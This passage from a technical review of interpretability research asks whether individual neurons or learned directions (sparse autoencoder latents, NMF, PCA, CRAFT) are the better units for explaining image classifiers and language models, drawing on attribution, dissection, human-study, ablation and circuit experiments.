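| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Total | +6 | −1 | +5 |

The neuron account is the bottom row and the direction account is the last column. Both add up to 5, so the total cannot show which is right. However, only the neuron account contains a unit that opposes the prediction. If the network represents fur along (1, 1)/√2 and snouts along (1, −1)/√2, both concepts support the prediction, and reporting the second neuron as evidence against it would be misleading. If the concepts lie along the axes instead, the second neuron is real evidence against the prediction, and the direction account hides it.

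Other rotations split the total of 5 differently. As the pair of perpendicular directions turns, the contribution of one takes every value between about −1.04 and 6.04, and the other contributes the rest. If one direction points along a, it contributes the whole 5 and the other contributes nothing. This last split is exact but useless as an explanation, because the only direction that contributes is defined by the input being explained.

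The same freedom exists in earlier layers. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* gives the relevance of a direction uₖ as

Rₖ = (uₖ · a)(uₖ · c)

where each entry of c is a neuron's relevance divided by its activation. In the example above, c is simply w. The formula holds for LRP and for several other attribution methods, and for any perpendicular set of directions the relevances add up to the neurons' total.

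*Disentangled Explanations* uses this freedom to look for subspaces with high average relevance across many images, so that the result does not depend on one input. For the class "basketball" in a VGG-16, it found four subspaces, which seem to represent the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. This explanation is as exact as one based on neurons, so the choice between them has to depend on whether the units correspond to something the network uses.

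### Fewer directions than neurons leave a residual

Exactness does distinguish neurons from small sets of directions. With fewer directions than neurons, the best available description is usually

a = Uv + r

where r is the residual, the part of the activations that the directions miss. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that several popular methods all try to make r small. They collect the activations of many images and look for the U and v that minimise the total of ‖a − Uv‖². K-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) differ only in the conditions they place on U and v. Sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme, with the condition that few strengths are nonzero and that a network computes them.

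Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the first three methods on the last layer of a ResNet-50, averaging over ten classes. The error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction. Instability measures how much the directions change when the method is applied to a different subset of the images.

| Method | Condition | Relative error | Strengths equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each activation has exactly one concept | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
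| NMF | No negative numbers in U or v | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| PCA | Directions are perpendicular | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |

The 95% figure for k-means implies about 20 directions per class. All three methods left large residuals, whereas neurons would have zero error and zero instability by construction. Fel, Boutin and colleagues favour NMF as a compromise. PCA has the lowest error, but it finds directions along which the images vary, so it can miss a dog's head if every picture of the class contains one.

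CRAFT also uses NMF. For a new image, it keeps the directions fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that best reconstruct the image's activations. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. This explanation of the mistake is useful even though the reconstruction is approximate.

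The size of the residual does not reliably show how much of the prediction is missing. If we keep only the direction (1, 1)/√2 in the two-neuron example, the reconstruction is (2, 2) and the residual is (1, −1). The reconstruction captures 80% of the squared length of the activations but contributes only 2 of the 5 points of output, and the residual contributes the other 3.

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, therefore measured the effect on the prediction directly. In the last layer, the class score splits into a concept part, a residual part and a bias b:

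score = w · Uv + w · r + b

They dropped the residual and compared the network's predictions with the original ones, using between 5 and 50 directions per class. More directions brought the predictions closer. PCA was the most faithful, NMF was close behind and clustering was worst. With 30 or more directions from NMF or PCA, dropping the residual reduced accuracy by 2–5% when the network had to choose among its top five classes. In experiments with people, however, NMF's directions were easier to interpret than those from PCA or clustering.

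Vielhaben and colleagues restore exactness by keeping the remainder as an extra, unnamed subspace. In their explanation of a picture of a police van, the concepts appear to be windows, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. The remainder mostly covers the background and counts against the class. To measure how much the named concepts cover, Vielhaben and colleagues define a completeness score

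η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²

where w⊥ is the part of the class weights that lies outside all the concepts. For the police van, η was about 0.5, so half of the squared length of the weights belonged to the unnamed remainder. A neuron-based explanation can have a similar gap despite its exact total, because part of the relevance goes to neurons that nobody can interpret.

### More directions than neurons need a rule

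With more directions than neurons, the reconstruction can be exact again, but the strengths are no longer unique. Suppose a dictionary for the two-neuron layer contains both axes and the direction (1, 1)/√2. At least two lists of strengths reconstruct (3, 1) exactly:

| Strengths | Contributions to the output | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | +6, −1, 0 | 4 |
| 2, 0, 1.41 | +4, 0, +1 | 3.41 |

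Both lists have two active units, so a rule that only counts active units ranks them equally. The penalty in the original sparse autoencoders favours a low total strength, so it selects the second list. The opposing unit then disappears from the explanation, although the activations, weights and output are unchanged. Anyone who reports that nothing in the layer counted against a prediction should therefore check whether this depends on the sparsity rule.

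Methods that fit a small dictionary for each class have a related difficulty. Fel, Boutin and colleagues point out that these dictionaries together usually contain more directions than the layer has neurons. At 20 directions per class, ImageNet's thousand classes would need 20,000 directions for a layer of 2,048 neurons. This causes no trouble within one class, because the method uses only that class's directions. But in one of their examples, the network mistook an orange for a lemon because of the texture of its peel. Fully comparing the two class scores would involve two dictionaries with different units. Neurons avoid this problem, as does any single matrix U fitted to all the classes at once, because every class shares the same units.

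### How many units people can use

Finer divisions also give people more to read. Dreyer and colleagues warn that a single prediction may involve hundreds of concepts, which can overwhelm the person checking it.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how many concepts people can handle. In one example, they explain the prediction "bedroom" as a weighted sum of 37 concepts, from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, but 56.8% when it used 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts.

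Even short explanations helped little. With 8 concepts, participants predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw example images instead, with standard deviations of 24 and 30 percentage points. The concepts had ordinary names taken from labelled datasets. Interpreting a neuron from a page of reference images could well take more effort than understanding a named concept.

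A limit of about 30 concepts is just enough for the explanations that Zhang and colleagues tested, but far too low for some others. To reach a completeness of 0.5, Vielhaben and colleagues needed an average of 146.7 single directions from PCA, compared with 4.8 subspaces. The subspaces had an average of 44.2 dimensions each, or about 212 in total, so using them shortened the list of concepts without reducing the number of dimensions. Another version of the method needed only 2.7 subspaces, but these were so broad that they were hard to tell apart.

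The 2,048 neurons reconstruct the layer exactly only if the explanation includes all of them. A person who looks at the ten most relevant neurons has an approximate explanation, and the other 2,038 neurons are its residual. Exact reconstruction therefore benefits a human reader less than it benefits software that processes every neuron, such as SemanticLens.

### What the nonlinearity adds

Defenders of the neuron view can accept all of this and still argue for the neuron axes, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This distinguishes the axes from every other set of directions that reconstructs the activations exactly.

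Suppose two inputs give the layer the values (3, −1) and (2, 0) before the ReLU. Both have a strength of 1.41 along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The ReLU turns them into (3, 0) and (2, 0), whose strengths along that direction are 2.12 and 1.41. The direction's strength before the ReLU therefore does not determine its strength afterwards. It always does for a neuron, because a neuron's direction lies along an axis, and only such directions have this property. Defenders therefore have a reason to prefer the account with +6 and −1, and this reason does not depend on the contributions adding up.

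The axes also make experiments easier to interpret. Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 from the activations (3, 1) leaves (1, −1), which a ReLU layer can never produce. Switching off either neuron leaves (0, 1) or (3, 0), which are possible states, though they may be unusual. Fel, Boutin and colleagues raise the same concern about PCA, whose reconstructions can contain negative activations. NMF avoids this problem by forbidding negative numbers. That constraint depends on the axes, because rotating the layer can give negative entries to a direction that had none. NMF therefore relies partly on the privileged basis without assuming that each neuron is a concept.

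The argument only works where a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. In a transformer, this rules out the residual stream and, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the queries, keys and values inside attention heads (the vectors that determine what information moves between tokens). The last hidden layer of an image classifier is a mixed case, because the ReLU before it singles out the axes, but the class scores are weighted sums, which can be written equally well in any basis.

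Features can share neurons even where the argument applies, as they did in the toy network that computed absolute values. The nonlinearity is a good reason to test the neuron axes first, but researchers still have to measure whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions.

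## Whether neurons are easier to interpret than other directions

Researchers have compared neurons with random directions to test whether neurons are easier to interpret than an arbitrary direction, and with learned directions to test whether those are easier to interpret than neurons. In image classifiers, neurons are clearly more interpretable than random directions when researchers score both against labelled images, but less interpretable than learned directions when people judge them. In language models, neurons have a small advantage over random directions, and one experiment found none.

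### Top images for neurons and for random directions

Activation maximisation describes a neuron by the images x with the highest φ(x) · e, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector and e is the neuron's axis. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, replaced e with a random direction and examined the top images for that direction. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top images for a neuron or a random direction also shared a theme.

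Szegedy and colleagues concluded that information about meaning lies in the whole space of activations, and that neuron axes are no better than random directions for inspecting it. They based this on rows of examples that they judged by eye, without counting how often a theme appeared. They acknowledged that this kind of analysis doesn't explain how a layer behaves on other inputs.

### Rotating a layer and counting its detectors

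Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the same claim quantitatively. They scored each channel against 1,197 labelled concepts, using the threshold and overlap score that Net2Vec later adopted. A channel counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This standard is lenient, because if the area a channel marks and the true area are the same size, a score of 0.04 means that they share only about 8% of it. Each layer is then scored by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so ten channels for dogs count once.

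They then rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. If f(x) is the layer's output and Q is a random rotation, the new coordinates are

r = Q f(x)

After the rotation, each coordinate is a random combination of all 256 channels. The rest of the network, g, can undo the rotation by computing g(Qᵀr), so its predictions stay the same. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as interpretable as neurons. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the size of the rotation.

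*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained to recognise scenes and one trained on ImageNet. Both networks lost many detectors. The researchers also retrained the upper layers of a scene network, once with the rotation and once without. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it, so the network could learn the task almost equally well from either set of coordinates. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its neurons are interpretable.

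How well concepts align with neurons also depends on how the network was built and trained. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, left accuracy about the same but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns. Tripling the width of AlexNet's fifth layer to 768 channels produced many more unique detectors, as we would expect if concepts had been competing for channels. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048, added few. The researchers could not tell whether AlexNet had reached its limit for separating concepts or whether separating more would not have helped with the task.

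The rotation test shows that AlexNet's channels are better than random directions, but not that they are the best directions. On the same layer of an AlexNet, Fong and Vedaldi's learned combinations of filters usually scored at least as well as the best single filter.

### Sentences that activate BERT's neurons

In one language model, random directions were as easy to interpret as neurons. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied an early transformer that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The paper calls each number a neuron, although the numbers come from the model's final hidden state, where no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. The researchers collected the ten sentences that scored highest on each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and also drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a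 pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences that fitted a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| Random draws | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

The patterns also differed between collections of text. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four collections of text, the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

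Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the layout of BERT's activation space. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with a common theme. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the theme changes from one collection to the next. A few unusual sentences added to the effect. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay furthest from the others took 48% of the top places, but the patterns remained when the researchers removed these sentences.

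Some of BERT's neurons did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. It did for roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four collections, still far more than expected by chance. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most are a poor way to find such a trend, because they may also share other themes.

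### Axes that different language models share

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found a small advantage for the axes of language models. It studied 12 models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Like the BERT study, it tested the coordinates of the residual stream, not the activations inside the MLPs.

The method compares a language model's coordinates with the coordinates of other language models, brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. For each of these targets, the researchers find the single coordinate that correlates with it best on one part of the data, then measure the correlation on the rest. They do this for the model's own axes, for random rotations, and for a rotation trained to maximize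 the correlations.

When the targets were other language models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. For two sets of brain scans, rotation lowered the average from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052. For linguistic properties, the original axes scored 0.018 to 0.054 higher on average. The differences are small but consistent. All 12 models showed them in the comparisons with other models and with brains, and at least nine did for each kind of linguistic property.

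The trained rotation did better still in every model and on every kind of target, usually by a wide margin. A single rotation also worked about as well across all the linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each. This is partly to be expected, because the tasks involve only 23 target variables and even the smallest models have hundreds of coordinates. Still, it shows that the original axes leave plenty of room for improvement.

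de Varda and colleagues separate two reasons for calling an axis special. An axis may recur in independently trained systems, or it may match a property that people can name. Neither implies the other, since two networks could share an axis that means nothing to a person. Their results support both, though only weakly. Most of the preference for the original axes developed during training: in a series of smaller models, the advantage over random rotations rose from 0.003 at the start to 0.014 at the end.

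Research on vision and hearing has found stronger preferences for particular axes. Khosla and colleagues, who introduced the matching method, found that the axes of sensory brain areas and of vision and hearing networks agree better than rotated ones do. According to de Varda and colleagues, these axes come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) discusses this agreement and presents a theoretical result in which task demands produce the preferred axes. Some of the brain evidence comes from scans that measure voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, so agreement between a voxel and a network's neuron is not evidence that a single brain cell represents the same thing.

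### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Coordinates tested | Measure | Result against random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Upper layers of image classifiers | Top images, judged by eye | No visible difference |
| Bau and colleagues | Channels of a convolutional layer | Overlap with labelled areas across a dataset | Neurons much better |
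| Bolukbasi and colleagues | BERT's final hidden state | Top ten sentences, judged by annotators | No difference |
| de Varda and colleagues | Residual stream of 12 language models | Correlation across all held-out inputs | Original axes slightly better |

The two experiments that looked only at top examples found no difference, while the two that scored a whole dataset found one. A calculation shows how this can happen. In a layer of 256 neurons, a random direction typically gives each neuron a weight of about 1/16. Suppose one neuron reaches 80 on a few pictures of dogs, and the other neurons together make the direction's value vary by about 1. The dog neuron adds 5 on those pictures, enough to rank them at the top. On an ordinary picture of a dog, where the neuron reaches only 8, it adds 0.5, which is hidden by the variation. The direction is therefore a poor detector of dogs across the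 whole dataset, even though its top images all show dogs.

Zhou and colleagues found a case of this kind in AlexNet. The top images for one rotated direction consistently showed heads, but the direction overlapped less with the labelled heads across the whole dataset than the best single channel did. They applied both measures to the same direction, so the choice of network or layer cannot explain why the measures disagree.

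The type of layer probably matters as well. The last hidden layers of AlexNet are fully connected, so each neuron receives input from the entire layer below rather than from a small patch of the image. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that neurons in such layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. An image generated to activate one of them was a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Neurons like these have a smaller advantage in interpretability over random directions than the cleaner channels of a convolutional layer do.

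A missing nonlinearity may explain why the axes have little or no advantage in BERT and in the residual stream. But it cannot explain the disagreement over AlexNet, which has ReLUs in both its convolutional and fully connected hidden layers.

The choice of data can also produce or hide a pattern, as the changing themes of neuron 221 show. Network Dissection reduces this risk by combining several image collections, but it gives a low score to any neuron or direction that represents a concept not labeled in them.

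### How close a neuron comes to a single concept

A neuron can be easier to interpret than every random direction and still respond to many things. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* therefore examined how selective the best neurons are in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The tables described emergency department patients, and the concepts were diagnostic categories. The "neurons" were the 192 coordinates of the embeddings in each of the model's 12 layers, 2,304 in total.

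The measure starts from how much information each neuron carries about a concept. If a fraction q of all neurons carry at least as much as neuron i, the neuron's surprisal for the concept is −log q. Selectivity is the share of the neuron's total surprisal that belongs to one concept:

selectivity = surprisal for the concept / sum of surprisals for all concepts

Suppose that one of the 2,304 neurons is the most informative about transport accidents, which gives it a surprisal of 7.74. If it is exactly average for ten other concepts, its surprisal for each is 0.69, and its selectivity is 7.74/14.7, or 0.53. The measure is strict, and it becomes stricter as researchers add concepts to the list.

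Most neurons were neither unusually informative nor selective. For each of four prediction tasks, the researchers picked the neuron and concept with the best balance of informativeness and selectivity. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron linked to congenital conditions in a model predicting transfers to intensive care. A second neuron, linked to transport accidents, scored 0.62. These two results were statistically significant, but the selectivities of 0.53 and 0.30 for the other two tasks were not. No neuron came close to responding to only one concept. The researchers did not test random rotations or a learned dictionary, so their results cannot show whether other directions would have been more selective.

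### People compare neurons with learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of neurons with learned directions in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, a study of human judgements. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, and had to choose which of two more images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right half the time. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with learned directions.

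The researchers tested 80 neurons from a ResNet50 and 80 from a VGG16, spread over many layers. They paired each neuron with a direction in four steps:

1. Find the 300 images that activate the neuron most.
2. Run CRAFT on the activations of the neuron's whole layer for these images, which gives ten directions.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Rank a larger set of images along this direction to choose its examples.

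In one trial of the first experiment, the contrasting images were mostly of monkeys, so participants could find the answer by ruling out the monkey without working out what the neuron responded to. To avoid this flaw in the second and third experiments, the researchers chose contrasting images from the same or related categories as the unit's top images.

| Experiment | Network | Correct answers, neurons | Correct answers, learned directions |
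|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| 2. Matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3. Matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The learned directions were significantly better in all three experiments. If we assume that participants in the second experiment either saw the pattern or guessed, they saw it in about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with directions. The directions also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no significant trend.

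A direction that people recognise easily is of little use if it hardly affects the network's output. Colin and colleagues therefore estimated how sensitive the class score was to each neuron and direction. The score was about as sensitive to the directions as to the neurons in ResNet50, and slightly more sensitive to the directions in VGG16.

The study is strong evidence that a neuron's top images often contain a more coherent subset and that a direction can isolate it, but weaker evidence for replacing all of a layer's neurons with a dictionary. The researchers fitted each set of ten directions to a single neuron's top images and tested only one of the ten. For a neuron that responds to dogs and trumpets, for example, they would have compared the whole neuron with a direction for dogs alone. Anyone explaining the neuron would also need the direction for trumpets, and the study doesn't show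 whether people would recognise that one as easily. Colin and colleagues say that dictionaries fitted to whole layers still need testing. They also found that matching the categories had only partly removed the flaw in the task.

Evidence from language models also suggests that directions are easier to interpret than neurons, but it is more limited. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which one author rated 162 neurons and learned directions. That author found the directions much easier to interpret, but one person's ratings cannot show how far other people would agree.

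### Ranking networks by their neurons

The choice of unit can also change which network appears more interpretable. Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) automated a similar image-matching task, replacing human participants with a measure of visual similarity. Colin and colleagues cite scores from that work of 89.3% for VGG16's neurons and 87.4% for ResNet50's. In the human study, the two networks' neurons did not differ significantly. But with learned directions, ResNet50 scored 85.1% and VGG16 scored 81.5%.

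Colin and colleagues explain this by arguing that ResNet50 has more superposition, so its neurons hide more of its structure. To support this, they measured how close each learned direction d is to a single axis in a layer of p neurons:

H = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the direction's entries, and ‖d‖₂ is its length. H is 1 for a direction along an axis and 0 for one that gives every neuron the same weight. The average H was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

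This difference shows that ResNet50's directions are spread over more neurons, but not that the network has more features than dimensions. In the earlier two-neuron layer, the perpendicular directions for fur and water both have an H of 0, even though the layer has no superposition. The warning about rankings holds whatever the cause, because a test of neurons will underrate a network whose concepts lie further from its axes than another network's do.

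### Testing only the strongest activations

Most of these tests cover a small part of what a neuron does. Colin and colleagues drew each neuron's examples from its top 150 images, and PURE's comparison used the top 100. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from such highly activating images. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the channel most.

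| Images included, from the strongest activation down | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

An image in the top 15 matters almost nine times as much as an average image, but 15 images are too few to account for much of the total effect. Strong activations matter more in later layers, where the top 10% of images account for 39% of the effect, compared with 12% in the first layer. The totals may exaggerate the importance of weak activations, because they count every change as positive. Thousands of tiny changes that help on some images and hurt on others would add up to a large share, even if their net effect were small.

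Weak activations can also mean something different from strong ones. One ResNet-50 channel activated strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Another responded to birds at every strength, but the kind of bird varied with the strength.

Testing only the top images could favour neurons. The snow channel would look monosemantic because its dog images rank too low to be included. The top images also make up a much smaller share of a typical neuron's active images than of a sparse direction's. If a neuron is active on 25,000 images and a learned direction on 500, the top 150 cover 0.6% of the neuron's active images and 30% of the direction's. Testing the full range of activations might reveal more unrelated concepts in the neuron and widen the gap between neurons and directions.

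It could also favour learned directions. The directions in the human study came from each neuron's 300 strongest images, so the method had fitted them to almost the same range that the experiment tested. Their weaker activations might be just as mixed as a neuron's. A neuron like the one for birds, which is consistent over its whole range, could be underrated because its top images show only some of the birds. Of the comparisons here, only the one by Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from across the range, and it still favoured the learned directions.

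People find it hard to judge the full range by eye, as earlier work by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ P(concept 1) + w₂ P(concept 2) + …

Each P is the probability that an image contains the concept. The explanation of the snow channel begins with weights of 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled". To score an explanation, the researchers use a separate image model to estimate the probabilities for new images, then compare the activations the explanation predicts with the real ones. Earlier methods that give each neuron a single short description did poorly on this test.

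The same test would work for learned directions, so researchers could use it to compare the two over their full range. Shi and colleagues point out that a high score would still not show that the network uses the feature.

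## Which units the network computes with

A unit can be easy to interpret even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. To find out whether the network uses a unit, researchers switch it off (ablation) or give it the value it would have on another input, and measure how the output changes.

### Deleting one unit at a time

An early dispute concerned class-selective units, whose responses differ greatly between classes of image. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) ablated units in image classifiers and compared each unit's selectivity with the effect on the loss. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ablating more selective units tended to affect the loss less (a correlation of −0.43). Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity was unrelated to the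 effect of ablation.

Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that some units matter for particular classes even when ablating them barely changes overall accuracy. For example, if ablating a unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on one of ten classes and raises it by 2 points on each of the others, average accuracy falls by only 0.2 points. Single units also mattered more than random directions for particular classes, but only slightly more for overall accuracy.

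These findings are compatible. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude, between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy that deleting it causes for any one class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, note that the class that loses accuracy is not always the one the unit is selective for. They also point out that ablation shows only whether a trained network relies on selective units, not whether it had to learn them. When they penalised selectivity during training, the networks did not need it, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that deleting selective neurons did more damage early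 in training than later.

### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Ablating one unit at a time can miss a function that several units share, so circuit research tests sets of units. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and should continue with "are", not "is". They paired each sentence with a counterfactual version that changes the subject's number, here "The parent". In harder sentences, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the verb has to agree with a noun further back. For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to evaluate it.

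They measure the behaviour by m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one. To test a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average activation over the dataset, which is called mean ablation. Two ratios then describe the circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

m(M) is the value for the intact model, m(∅) the value with every unit ablated, m(C) the value with only the circuit intact, and m(C̄) the value with only the circuit ablated. Each is an average over the sentences. If m(M) = 5, m(∅) = 1, m(C) = 4.6 and m(C̄) = 1.4, the faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and the completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Low completeness is good, despite the name, because it means the rest of the model cannot do the task without the circuit.

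To choose a circuit, the researchers scored all the units and kept the highest-scoring ones. They first used integrated gradients, which moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on the counterfactual sentence to its value on the original, averages the gradient of m along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. A unit with the same activation for "parent" and "parents" therefore scores zero.

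These scores produced the hundredfold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier. Circuits of MLP activations were smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. The scores for MLP activations had a wider spread and more outliers, so fewer units were needed to reach the same total effect. The high-scoring coordinates of the MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

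A better scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), closed the remaining gap. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants for each input. For example, Llama's activation function multiplies x by a factor that depends on x, and RelP holds that factor fixed when computing the gradient. RelP also corrects for double counting in the MLPs, which multiply two functions of their input. If the functions have the values 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each value by its gradient gives 6 for each function, or 12 in total. RelP halves the gradients, so each function receives 3 and the total is 6. This preserves the total from layer to layer, as in LRP.

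With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons. RelP improved the SAE circuits only slightly or not at all, so part of SAEs' earlier advantage came from the scoring method. Neurons also remained competitive with SAEs in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

The comparison was generous to SAEs in one respect, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an additional unit.

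The 200 neurons account for the model's choice between singular and plural, not for everything it does to produce the verb. Mean ablation preserves whatever is the same in every sentence of a template, so a neuron that only signals that a verb comes next could be left out of the circuit without hurting its performance.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, RelP selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of them, picked out 23 neurons that seemed particularly meaningful, and sorted these into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used transcoders to find matching groups in a different model.

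The researchers then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that the model finds the state as an intermediate step and that small groups of neurons contribute to it. It is weaker evidence that the groups are named correctly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". Selecting the neurons by hand also left out 234 of the 257.

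Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and even more connections. On the agreement task, a circuit with over 80% faithfulness had about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. The researchers therefore want better ways to group and describe neurons.

### What the benchmark tested

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAE features were no better than plain coordinates of hidden vectors. It calls any such coordinate a "neuron", whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. The vectors in this comparison came from the residual stream or, for one task, from the outputs of attention heads. None were MLP activations, so the result seems to support the same conclusion only for plain coordinates, not for neurons in the strict sense.

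The test checks whether a set of units represents a known step in a calculation. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carrying. If researchers have found the units that represent the carried 1, copying their values from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

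For plain coordinates and for SAE latents, a learned mask selects which ones to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns the directions themselves, using examples for which the correct result of the swap is known. As a baseline, the researchers also swapped the whole vector. The table gives the average score over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Step in the calculation | Model | DAS | Plain coordinates | SAE latents | Whole vector |
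|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer in a simple multiple-choice question | Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer to an easy science question | Llama 3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Carried one in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carried one in addition | Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

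DAS usually had the highest average, but the differences were often smaller in the best layer and sometimes reversed. All the methods did poorly on the carried one, and the Gemma results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may represent a carried one nonlinearly or not at all.

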